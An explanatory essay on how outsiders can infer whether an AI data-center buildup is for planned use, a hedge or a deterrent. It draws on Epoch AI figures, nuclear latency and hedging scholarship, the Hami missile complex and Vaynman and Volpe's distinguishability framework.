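# Inferring the intended use of AI compute buildups

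## What a compute buildup is and why its purpose is hard to read

A compute buildup is a visible increase in the stock of chips, data centers or power supply that a state or company holds for artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means computing capacity, which depends on the number and speed of the AI chips. Outsiders can see much of a buildup, because the buildings are large, the electricity has to come from somewhere, and many of the builders file public accounts. But they cannot see its purpose. A hall full of chips looks the same from outside whether it will serve paying customers next month, stands ready for a use that its owner has yet to choose (a hedge), or exists partly so that a rival will notice it (a deterrent).

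### What the hardware does

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Each operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Analysts measure the size of a computing task in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts also need a common unit for counting them. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 "H100-equivalents". The unit is based on data-sheet speeds, which can differ from real performance.

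The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets the very large number of adjustable values in a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT. The chips process a huge body of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and correct the values a little each time. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and a single chatbot reply takes around 10^14, so one run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Developers also spend heavily on experiments and on models that they never release. At the three developers that Ostrovsky compares, the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development spending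 on compute.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. It adds that developers may use the same site to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers.

The size of a compute buildup is usually given as electrical power, which Epoch AI divides into four levels: the chips, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment, and the whole facility. The third level, IT power, covers servers, switches and storage but not cooling or other overhead. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the equipment around each chip, which gives about 1.27 kilowatts of IT power per H100. The whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more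 power than its IT equipment.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI), at 1,246 megawatts and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, above it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

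### Capacity, activity and intent

A compute buildup raises three separate questions that commentary often conflates: how much capacity exists, what it is being used for now, and what its owner intends it for. Capacity is a physical quantity that an analyst can state in megawatts or H100-equivalents. Current use depends on which programs are running and for whom. Intent depends on what people have decided, promised or planned.

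A data center's capacity is limited evidence of how it is being used. Delivered chips may not be installed yet. A working data center's average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its maximum, and it can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services, so a system's location does little to identify its users. Ownership is an equally poor guide. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the arrangement for any particular site is often secret. Epoch AI's table of large sites lists an owner but no user for a CoreWeave data center in Denton, Texas, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026.

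Knowing who uses the compute does not reveal what they use it for. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Its total stock of compute roughly quadrupled during this shift, and someone counting its chips would have seen only the growth.

Inferring intent from activity is even harder, as Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, shows. Musk's SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models there, but rented the site to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says engineers ran into delays on the links to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and that the site's mix of chip generations slowed the faster chips. That explanation is Bloomberg's, but Anthropic's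 *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* confirms an agreement to use all of the site's compute.

Even a perfect view of what a site is running now may not reveal why it was built or how it will be used later. Colossus 1 now runs Anthropic's models, but it was not built to rent out, and SpaceX might not keep leasing it. Musk has described a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and has said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". Public records can add to the confusion. Epoch AI's table lists the same user for a site at every date, so its entry for Colossus 1 in September 2024, when the site was new, already names Anthropic.

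The eventual use of a buildup is sometimes not planned at the start. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio began in 2017 as a conventional data center and turned to frontier AI only in early 2025, with its power due to rise from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Meta very likely had no plan for a frontier AI program when it put up the first buildings, so studying them would probably not have revealed one. GlobeSt also describes "phantom" data centers, for which developers seek an allocation of electricity without firm plans to build anything.

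### Who watches, and why

Governments watch compute buildups because they expect compute to bring military and political power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the countries that host the data centers will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and warns that authoritarian states with a lead could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. The paper advocates an alliance of democracies, so a reader may discount its claims somewhat. But a government that holds a similar view will care more about what a rival intends to do with its compute than about how much it has.

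Investors most need to know whether a data center is in use. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of the country's output, according to the same paper. In the paper's financial model, a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity. An empty data center brings in no revenue, even if its owner sees strategic value in it.

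Rival developers look at capacity first, because it limits how large a model a competitor can train and how many experiments it can run. The available estimates are rough. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and about 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, with margins of error so wide that Google DeepMind could have more.

Much of what these groups know comes from open-source researchers, who work from material anyone can obtain or buy, such as satellite images, building permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which announced its data center database, named the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as the audience and said that the true capacity of these sites had until then been opaque. Open-source work has revealed a great deal about capacity and is starting to reveal something about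 activity. Epoch AI's table of large sites has columns for owner and user but none for purpose, and it is hard to see how an outsider would fill one in.

### An invented site

Suppose a company with both commercial and defence customers opens a data center holding 100,000 H100-class chips. The quantities in this invented example are realistic. At 700 watts each, the chips alone need 70 megawatts. Applying Epoch AI's multiplier gives a total IT power of about 127 megawatts, and cooling and other overhead bring the facility's total to between 150 and 190 megawatts. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site would cost a little under $5 billion, with about two thirds of that going to computing equipment.

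At the data-sheet figure of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, such a site could perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days. Real runs fall well short of data-sheet speed; at a third of it, the same run would take about two and a half weeks. If the company served a chatbot instead, the data-sheet limit would be around two million replies a second, though the practical figure would again be much lower. The company could do either job, split the chips between them, or alternate.

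The invented site would also have been much stronger evidence of frontier training in 2024 than it is now. In September 2024, Colossus 1 held the world record with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and an outsider who found a second site of that size would reasonably have suspected an attempt to train a frontier model. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 is now almost fifteen times as large as the invented site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer the scale of frontier training.

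From above, the site is a group of big plain buildings with rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and a substation. The company may be planning to sell a chatbot to the public, training its own model, renting the chips to a developer that prefers to stay unnamed, or sorting surveillance images for a defence ministry. It might have bought early because it feared that someone would cut off its chip supply, or because it wanted a competitor or a foreign government to take note. All of these purposes are compatible with the same chips, cooling and substation. The customer list does not help either, since this company has both commercial and defence customers and could move capacity from one to the other without new construction.

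Better photographs would improve the estimate of a site's capacity but reveal little about its purpose. Intent lies in contracts, budgets, minutes and people's heads, and it can change after construction, as it did at Colossus 1. The company may also have several purposes at once, or may not have settled on any. For example, the board might have approved the money on a forecast of commercial demand, while the defence division counts on a share of the chips and the finance director sees the site as something to rent out if the other uses disappoint. Each would honestly give a different answer about what the site is for, so the site may have no single purpose. An observer can still estimate how likely each purpose is on the evidence available at a given date, and how quickly the company could move from one to another.

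## Planned use, hedge or deterrent

To estimate how likely each purpose is, analysts need definitions that are distinct and predict different behaviour. A buildup is for *planned use* when the builder already intends to run particular civilian or military work on it. It is a *hedge* when the builder wants to be able to choose a use later, or wants protection in case a supplier cuts it off. It is a *deterrent* when the builder wants a rival to know about the capacity and change its behaviour as a result.

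Each definition implies what the builder would have done in other circumstances. A builder with a planned use would have cancelled the project if the work had disappeared. A hedger would have gone ahead without definite work for the compute, but would have built less if it had been sure of its future needs and supplies. The builder of a deterrent would have built less if no rival could learn of the site. None of the definitions depends on whether the purpose is military. Compute for a surveillance system that a defence ministry has ordered is planned use, and a company that buys chips mainly to discourage a competitor has built a deterrent.

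The table sets out what each reading predicts. The predictions are deductions from the definitions, not findings from past cases.

| | Planned use | Hedge | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows the schedule of the work, such as contracts, model releases or a procurement program | Runs ahead of any settled work, or bunches before an expected shortage or export ban | Follows a rival's moves, or comes before a negotiation or crisis |
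| Utilization | High soon after the chips arrive | Low, or high with work that the owner can easily displace | Matters little, provided the rival believes that the capacity works |
| Publicity | As much as suits customers, recruitment or secrecy | Little about purpose; a buyer who fears an export ban has reason to keep quiet about its stock | The rival has to learn of the capacity, from an announcement or by seeing it |
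| Protection | In proportion to the value of the work | Covers the ability to switch uses: spare parts, independent power, staff with security clearance | Enough to make a rival doubt that an attack would destroy the capacity |
| Reversibility | Low while the work lasts | High, with short leases and equipment that suits several uses | High if the builder wants a concession in return for stopping, low if it wants to show commitment |

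No single row is enough to identify the intended use. Low utilization fits a hedge or a deterrent, but it also fits a planned use that has been delayed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory because it lacked powered buildings to plug them into. An outsider might mistake such chips for a reserve.

### Latency and hedging in the nuclear literature

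Scholars of nuclear weapons have worked on this problem the longest, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* describes latency in terms of capability alone, as having many or all of the technologies, materials and skills that a nuclear weapon requires, without full operational weaponization. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) use the word more narrowly, for capabilities that accumulate as an unintended result of peaceful or other military programs. They call it hedging when a state builds up the same capabilities deliberately and then holds back. They consider a state to be at the nuclear threshold if it could produce at least one device within roughly three to six months of deciding to.

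The narrower usage is tidier, but an observer who has seen only the plants cannot apply it, because under it latency and hedging differ only in what the leaders want. Levite and Dalton make the same point by comparing the problem to mountaineering, where walkers and people heading for the summit share the path on the lower slopes. Pilat's broader sense of latency, the ability to obtain a military capability quickly without yet having it, is easier to apply to compute.

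*Never Say Never Again*, published by Levite in 2002, introduced hedging to this literature as a distinct strategy. Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many states were hedging, which he placed between pursuing a weapon and abandoning the pursuit.

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, lists hedging as one of four strategies, alongside an open sprint to the bomb, a hidden program, and pursuit under a major power's protection. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedging into three types, which Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out as a sequence of questions. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it does not, Narang expects technical hedging, in which the state develops relevant technology and takes the position "explicitly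 not now, but implicitly not never". If it does but has a formal guarantee from a great power, he expects insurance hedging, in which the state would build a weapon if a particular condition were met, such as the loss of the guarantee. A state with a threat, no guarantee and no domestic agreement on building a weapon is a hard hedger, whose position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

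Under this scheme, an observer looks at the builder's circumstances, because any of the three types of hedger could own the same reprocessing plant. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, finds the theory less rigorous than it looks, because it starts with states that hostile neighbours have already pushed toward a weapon and then treats whether they face a threat as an open question. Switzer also argues that a signed guarantee matters less than whether the state believes its protector will honour it. This second criticism is more serious for an observer, because a government's private confidence in an ally is about as hard to see as its intentions.

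Japan is Narang's leading case of insurance hedging. It has had many of the capabilities needed for a weapon since the 1970s, above all the ability to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably build weapons within months. Japan has declared tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, counts 8 kilograms as enough for a first weapon. Japan has built no weapon in half a century, though someone who knew only the size of its stock would expect a weapons program.

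Specialists still disagree about what Japan's capability is for. Levite and Dalton see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. According to Shaw, Narang thinks Japan consciously uses its civilian program as a "latent deterrent", a phrase Satoshi Morimoto used as defence minister. On this account, Japanese leaders have hinted at going nuclear whenever their security worsened, and the United States has responded each time by reaffirming its protection. If Narang is right, the same plants have had a planned civilian use while also serving as a hedge and a deterrent.

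Iran's equipment was more revealing. Levite and Dalton note that enriching uranium beyond 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses, and that Iran enriched to 60 percent, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing. It accumulated enough near-weapons-grade material for several bombs. A purely civilian purpose was therefore very hard to believe, but Iran's leaders may have wanted a weapon, a lasting ability to build one quickly, or something to trade away. Levite and Dalton write that during the Biden administration, American assessments of the threat's severity came to depend on what analysts believed about the leaders' intentions.

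Past observers have more often erred toward alarm. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates and academic studies repeatedly found weapons intent where there was little or none, largely because analysts did not seriously consider other motives for the same activity. Levite and Dalton list 21 states that explored nuclear weapons without acquiring them, including Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and Indonesia. The proportion of states that stopped short does not transfer to data centers, but analysts could easily repeat the error there, since someone looking for military programs may never ask what a commercial planner would have done with the same money.

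### How latency can deter or coerce without a weapon

A state that could build a weapon can influence others before building one. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, accepts that countries seem to gain some deterrent capacity from being close to a weapon, though he finds the concept slippery. Levite and Dalton describe several ways this might work. A state can warn that it will build the bomb if attacked. It can promise to match a rival, as Saudi leaders have said they would if Iran acquired nuclear weapons. Or it can offer to stop in return for something, as Sweden did in the 1950s, when it gained American civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection.

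All of these require the rival to believe both a threat, that the state will go ahead if its demands are refused, and a promise, that it will hold back if they are met. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that technical progress makes the threat easier to believe and the promise harder to believe, so bargaining works best at an intermediate stage of progress.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that giving in would cost the rival an amount C, and that the state's acquisition of a weapon would cost the rival D. Let p be the probability that the state builds the weapon if the rival refuses, and q the probability that it builds the weapon even if the rival gives in. Refusing then has an expected cost of pD, and giving in has an expected cost of C + qD. The rival does better to give in when

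C < (p − q) × D.

Some invented values show the effect of progress. For a state with a rudimentary program, p might be 0.1 and q 0.05, so the rival would pay up to 5 percent of D to stop it. With a working enrichment plant, p might rise to 0.6 and q only to 0.1, so the rival would pay up to 50 percent of D. If the state is weeks from a bomb, p might be 0.9 but q 0.7, because the rival suspects that the state will finish whatever happens. The rival would then pay at most 20 percent of D.

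Tristan A. Volpe places the favourable range around the ability to produce fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb. His 2017 cases are South Korea, Japan and North Korea. During the Cold War, for example, Japan threatened to keep its civilian program free of restrictions while it pressed Washington to return Okinawa. New Books Network's summary of his *Leveraging Latency* (2023) reports the same finding for Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

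The calculation leaves out the risk that a visible capability short of a weapon will provoke the attack its owner hoped to prevent. In Iran's case, Israel and the United States struck its nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began broader attacks in February 2026. Levite and Dalton suggest that leaders in Tehran could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had left them vulnerable.

### Hedges against lost supply, hedges toward military use

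The definition of a hedge covers two quite different motives for building up compute. A builder may fear losing its supply of chips, or it may want the option of military use later. Buying chips early in case of an embargo is insurance in the everyday sense, but it doesn't involve the great-power guarantee that is part of Narang's insurance hedging.

Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips are the clearest example. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling the A800, which complied with the rules because it had slower links between chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, amid fears that Washington would tighten the controls. Washington tightened them in October, and the new rules covered the A800. In November Tencent told investors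 that it had enough chips in stock to develop its Hunyuan language model for at least a couple more generations. About $4 billion of the reported orders were for delivery in 2024, after the new rules had taken effect, so counting orders as chips already delivered would probably have overstated how many chips the companies had.

The timing fits a hedge, but 2023 was also the year after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were buying all the AI chips they could get. Tencent's statement is better evidence of a hedge because it described a stock larger than the company needed immediately. Tencent also said what it would use the chips for and was unsure only whether it could buy more later, so its purchase combined a planned use with a hedge against lost supply.

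A state's hedge toward military use would involve different legal arrangements from a company's hedge against an embargo, but the facilities might look the same. The state might subsidize a commercial data center and reserve the right to take over part of it in an emergency, or simply rely on its power to requisition. In an emergency, the machines would switch to military work, and how much this mattered would depend partly on how long the conversion took. Chips that a company had bought in case of an embargo would continue the work they were already doing. An observer who confuses the two hedges may mistake a response to export controls for preparation for war, and may then recommend tighter controls, which would cause more stockpiling.

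Companies also build before they have customers, and some say so. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in October 2025 that his company should build early to be ready for the most optimistic forecasts of AI progress. If progress were slower, he said, Meta would use the extra compute in its existing business, and in the worst case it would slow construction until it had grown into what it had built. This is a hedge by the definition above, with ordinary commercial use as the fallback.

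Such statements deserve some caution. Both men were speaking to shareholders who worried about overspending, and a company that had misjudged demand would have reason to say much the same. Competitors also listen to these calls, and an announcement that a company will build regardless of demand may discourage them from trying to keep up. The words alone do not show whether the speaker intends this.

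### What analysts saw near Hami

The evidence for a deterrent is strongest when a builder pays for features that make sense only if it expects an attack. Analysts have been able to look for such features at a missile complex in the desert of western China. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported from satellite images that China was digging silos near Hami in eastern Xinjiang and had already put shelters over at least 14 of them. Republic World's *Never Seen Anything Like It*, a May 2026 Reuters story by Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, describes what China has since built in the wider area.

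The images show two octagonal installations southwest of the silos, one about 140 kilometers away and the other about 230. They contain housing for troops and large vehicles, with armored bunkers, fortified weapons stores, airfields and railheads alongside. Dirt roads, and conduits that may carry fiber-optic cable, run from the octagons to more than 80 concrete pads among rocky outcrops and dry creek beds. The northern octagon has satellite dishes and two large towers, and military vehicles exercised around it in April and May.

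Some of the scholars whom Reuters consulted concluded from these features that China wants to secure a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Scattered pads would let mobile launchers or air-defence batteries move about, so an attacker could not be sure of hitting them all. Bunkers protect crews and weapons, and buried cables would help orders get through after an attack. The analysts could also compare these features with the nearly 60 launch pads for medium-range nuclear missiles around Delingha that Kristensen had earlier identified in *Extensive Nuclear Missile Deployment Area Discovered in Central China*.

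They could not determine which weapons China would put on the pads, or whether the octagons house truck-mounted missiles or workshops for fitting warheads. All five scholars agreed that the complex could support the nuclear force but could also serve other military purposes. A third octagon, south of the Lop Nur nuclear test site, appears to be a target range with mock-ups of Western fighter jets, so the shape of the buildings is weak evidence of their function. China's wider intention is also unclear. A nuclear force that can survive an attack supports China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but it would equally support the nuclear threats that some Western officials expect in a war over Taiwan.

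The equivalent at a compute site would be spending that makes the capacity harder to destroy without making it better at computing. Possible examples are halls underground or under thick concrete, nearby air-defence batteries, and several duplicate sites when a single larger one would be cheaper. These examples are extrapolated from Hami, and most have commercial explanations. Companies spread across several sites when no single place can supply enough electricity, and they also install backup generators because outages are expensive. The reported delays on the links between Colossus 1 and its sister campuses suggest that dispersal slows communication, but a company short of power may have to accept that. Air defence is much harder to explain commercially, though a government might want to protect a valuable civilian site in wartime.

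A deterrent and a planned military use could both be strongly protected, so publicity is a better way to tell them apart. A defence ministry that ran its battle planning on a data center would want to protect it whether or not the protection impressed anyone, and might prefer that nobody knew which building held the system. A deterrent fails if the rival never hears of it, so its builder would have to let the rival learn at least that the capacity exists and would survive. This applies to deterrence based on a rival's fear of what the compute can do. A threat to sabotage the other side's data centers is another form of deterrence.

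### What idle chips cost

Levite, Narang and Volpe were writing about nuclear programs in these works, and applying their ideas to chips requires accounting for some large differences, including depreciation. Levite and Dalton note that fissile material does not significantly atrophy over time, although the facilities, knowledge and staff around it do. Chips lose value much faster than fissile material because better ones keep coming out.

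At an assumed $30,000 each, the 100,000 H100-class chips at the invented site from the previous section cost $3 billion. If they lose that value evenly over five years, the owner loses $600 million a year, or about $1.6 million a day, whether or not the chips are in use. This comes to about 68 cents per chip per hour. Any customer who pays more than the cost of electricity and upkeep reduces the loss, and one who pays 68 cents per chip per hour above that cost covers it.

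An owner who wants to keep a choice open therefore has good reason to rent the chips out. Running a chip does not use it up the way burning uses up fuel, and the owner can take the capacity back later, for example under a 90-day notice period like the one Musk described for Colossus 1. For the owner of the invented site, leaving every chip idle would cost $600 million a year and give access about three months sooner. Few owners would pay that unless they expected an emergency in which weeks mattered, or could not let outsiders use the site. A compute hedge will therefore usually be in commercial use and look like planned use from outside.

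In this respect, AI compute is more like Japan's nuclear program than Iran's. Japan's nuclear industry served a civilian purpose and also gave the country the option of building a bomb. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium stood out because it had no plausible civilian purpose, and no grade of AI chip is as hard to explain commercially. AI also has no agreed equivalent of building a bomb, so a government cannot easily promise to stop short of it. This weakens any attempt to use compute as the states Volpe studied used their nuclear plants.

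A builder worried mainly about electricity or construction time can hedge more cheaply by securing the land, grid connection and buildings now and buying the chips when it needs them. At the invented site, everything except the computing equipment would cost about $1.6 billion, or around $80 million a year over an assumed life of 20 years. Empty halls with a large power connection may therefore be a better sign of a hedge than idle chips. However, they don't protect against an export ban, so a builder who fears one has to hold chips.

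The argument from depreciation is also weakest when a company fears a ban. Chips lose value because their owner could buy better ones, and a company under embargo may not be able to. The chips it already owns might even gain value as supplies ran short. If chips had a useful life of eight years instead of five, the annual loss at the invented site would fall from $600 million to $375 million. That makes a stockpile in boxes easier to justify, particularly for spares, though a company with the electricity to run the chips would still usually gain by using them. Governments are another exception, because a large defence ministry can afford $600 million a year and might pay that much for capacity that no customer has used.

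Another objection is that the argument makes a claim of hedging impossible to disprove. If a hedge looks like ordinary commercial use, a suspicious observer can call any busy data center a hedge, and no amount of commercial use will count against the claim. This is close to the mistake that Levite found in nuclear estimates. To avoid it, the observer needs evidence of something the builder gave up to keep its choice open, such as the rent it lost by insisting on a short notice period, or the extra money it spent on a secure hall that no paying customer had asked for. Much of that evidence would be in leases and procurement records, which satellite images do not show.

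## Whether the hardware reveals military or civilian use

Leases and procurement records are hard to get, so most observers have to start from the equipment. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that how much equipment reveals about a state's intent depends on whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state that only wants to keep what it has can buy defensive arms, and its neighbours can tell it from an aggressor. They also get some warning of an attack, because a state planning one has to build offensive weapons first. If the two look alike, each state's precautions alarm the others (the "security dilemma" of the title), and a buildup reveals little about intent.

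Jervis considers weapons that cannot move the most clearly defensive. Forts and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy his land. Mobile heavy artillery is most useful to a state that has to break through forts. Many weapons are harder to classify. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Aggressors also want forts, to hold one frontier while they attack across another.

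Jervis also observed that states draw stronger conclusions from projects with no commercial value. A new railway near a border is more alarming if no trade would travel on it. By that standard, few data centers would be alarming, since almost all could earn money. Jervis warned that the conclusions states draw from each other's projects are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others and so misread how others respond.

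### Distinguishability and integration

A data center could support either offence or defence, so those categories fit it awkwardly. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) address the prior question of whether an outsider can tell military from civilian use at all. They call this *distinguishability* and judge it by four attributes. The first is physical properties, such as the guns and armor that set a warship apart from a freighter. The second is the development path by which a state acquires the technology, which may be much the same for military and civilian versions. The third is deployment patterns, meaning where and how armed forces use the technology compared with businesses. The fourth is how fast an owner could convert civilian capacity to military work, since a slow conversion gives other states more time to notice.

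Their other concept, *integration*, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It matters because inspecting a widely used technology can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. They rated each technology high or low on both dimensions and wrote case studies of the attempts to limit it. Several technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

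| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreement was possible in some cases, through a narrow ban or intensive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

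Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

Long-range rockets are the most instructive case because their military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart at first and became easier to distinguish later. In 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities but could not separate the space program from the missile program, which used the same boosters and launch sites. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States demanded inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By 1971 space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into silos, so American analysts could tell them apart.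 The United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that produced the first limits on long-range missiles.

Space technology became harder to identify as military or civilian. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American space shuttle, then still under development, to be counted as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of these talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

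These cases support the theory but can't settle it, because Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves, two of the four groups are small, and political hostility also contributed to the failure of some of the talks. They also left compute out of the cases because they excluded components and means of production. Their appendix quickly rates some of the excluded technologies and puts both semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone, but no case study supports these ratings. They also point out that states had little reason to limit such technologies, so the absence of past agreements on computers is weak evidence that agreement is impossible.

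### The four attributes applied to compute

A large AI site is easy to find because a building that draws 150 megawatts is hard to hide. Its power use may even help show whether it is training a model. But nothing inside the building marks it as military, as guns do on a warship. In *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on how far outsiders can tell civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI models, Alan Hickey of OpenAI notes that computers assigned to climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planners.

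Hickey nevertheless rates the distinguishability of compute as low to medium, higher than that of a model's other ingredients, data (low) and algorithms (very low). His main reason is that battlefield equipment has to be durable, secure and reliable more than fast, so it will probably use older types of chip. An army that bought 100,000 of the fastest chips would therefore be unlikely to want them for its drones. It might want them for weapons research or for sorting surveillance images, which Hickey accepts could run on ordinary commercial chips. His argument is therefore weakest for the kind of military work that a large data center would do.

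Civilian and military models also share much of their development. Both can come from a single training run on general text. They diverge when someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Hickey notes that this dataset would reveal more about the owner's aims than the general text, but an observer outside the building sees neither, and fine-tuning takes little compute.

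Even inspectors with access to a factory floor can struggle to tell what equipment is for when it has both military and civilian uses. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into German factories to separate general-purpose machines from those built specially for war production. Drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, Vaynman and Volpe report that many machines could do both military and civilian work, and that the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work. AI chips are more like the general-purpose machines than the special gun-barrel lathes the inspectors were looking for.

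Civilian and military AI hardware could still diverge, as civilian and military rockets did, and Hickey suggests encouraging this. However, a defence ministry that can buy a better chip on the open market has little reason to wait for one made for military use.

Deployment patterns are more useful to an observer. A data center inside an army base probably serves the army. A government can make its military computing easy to recognize by keeping it in such places, or hide it by renting space in a commercial cloud. Finding a military data center is therefore good evidence of military use, but finding only commercial ones does little to rule it out.

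Speed of conversion is probably the least reassuring of the four attributes, because a chip can switch from one program to another without being rebuilt. How long the whole change takes depends on which use the observer fears, and the calculation below makes this more precise.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall into the dead zone, and their case for high integration is strong, since AI is spreading through both armies and economies. But the largest training sites have few owners and cost billions of dollars. That makes them a little like nuclear plants, which many states agreed to open to inspectors. The comparison is limited, because a big AI site may hold many customers' data and models. It also applies only to the very largest sites. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, warns that tracking the top 100 data centers, let alone the top 1,000,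 would be much harder.

### Proposals to make military use visible

If distinguishability can change, governments might be able to improve it deliberately. Hickey's model is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. He thinks the treaty was possible because both sides considered these missiles destabilizing and were confident they could recognize them. He acknowledges that there is no comparable agreement yet about which AI models are dangerous.

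He makes four proposals. States could agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves. They could share more information about what their models can do. They could use AI to search satellite images and sensor data for signs that another state is breaking an agreement. They could also restrict which weapons a model may control, because a missile or an armed drone is much easier to recognize than the software inside it.

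Hickey suggests sharing information through a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, states would test one another's models for particular abilities, probably starting with allies. This could build some trust, but it would cover only the models a state chose to submit, and fine-tuning could change a model soon after its test.

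Restricting weapons looks more practical than restricting models, and Hickey prefers it. Inspectors can count launchers, but he doubts they could confirm which model a weapon is running, because software is easy to change. The approach would also miss military work done entirely inside data centers, such as planning an operation or searching intercepted messages, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to interpret a compute buildup.

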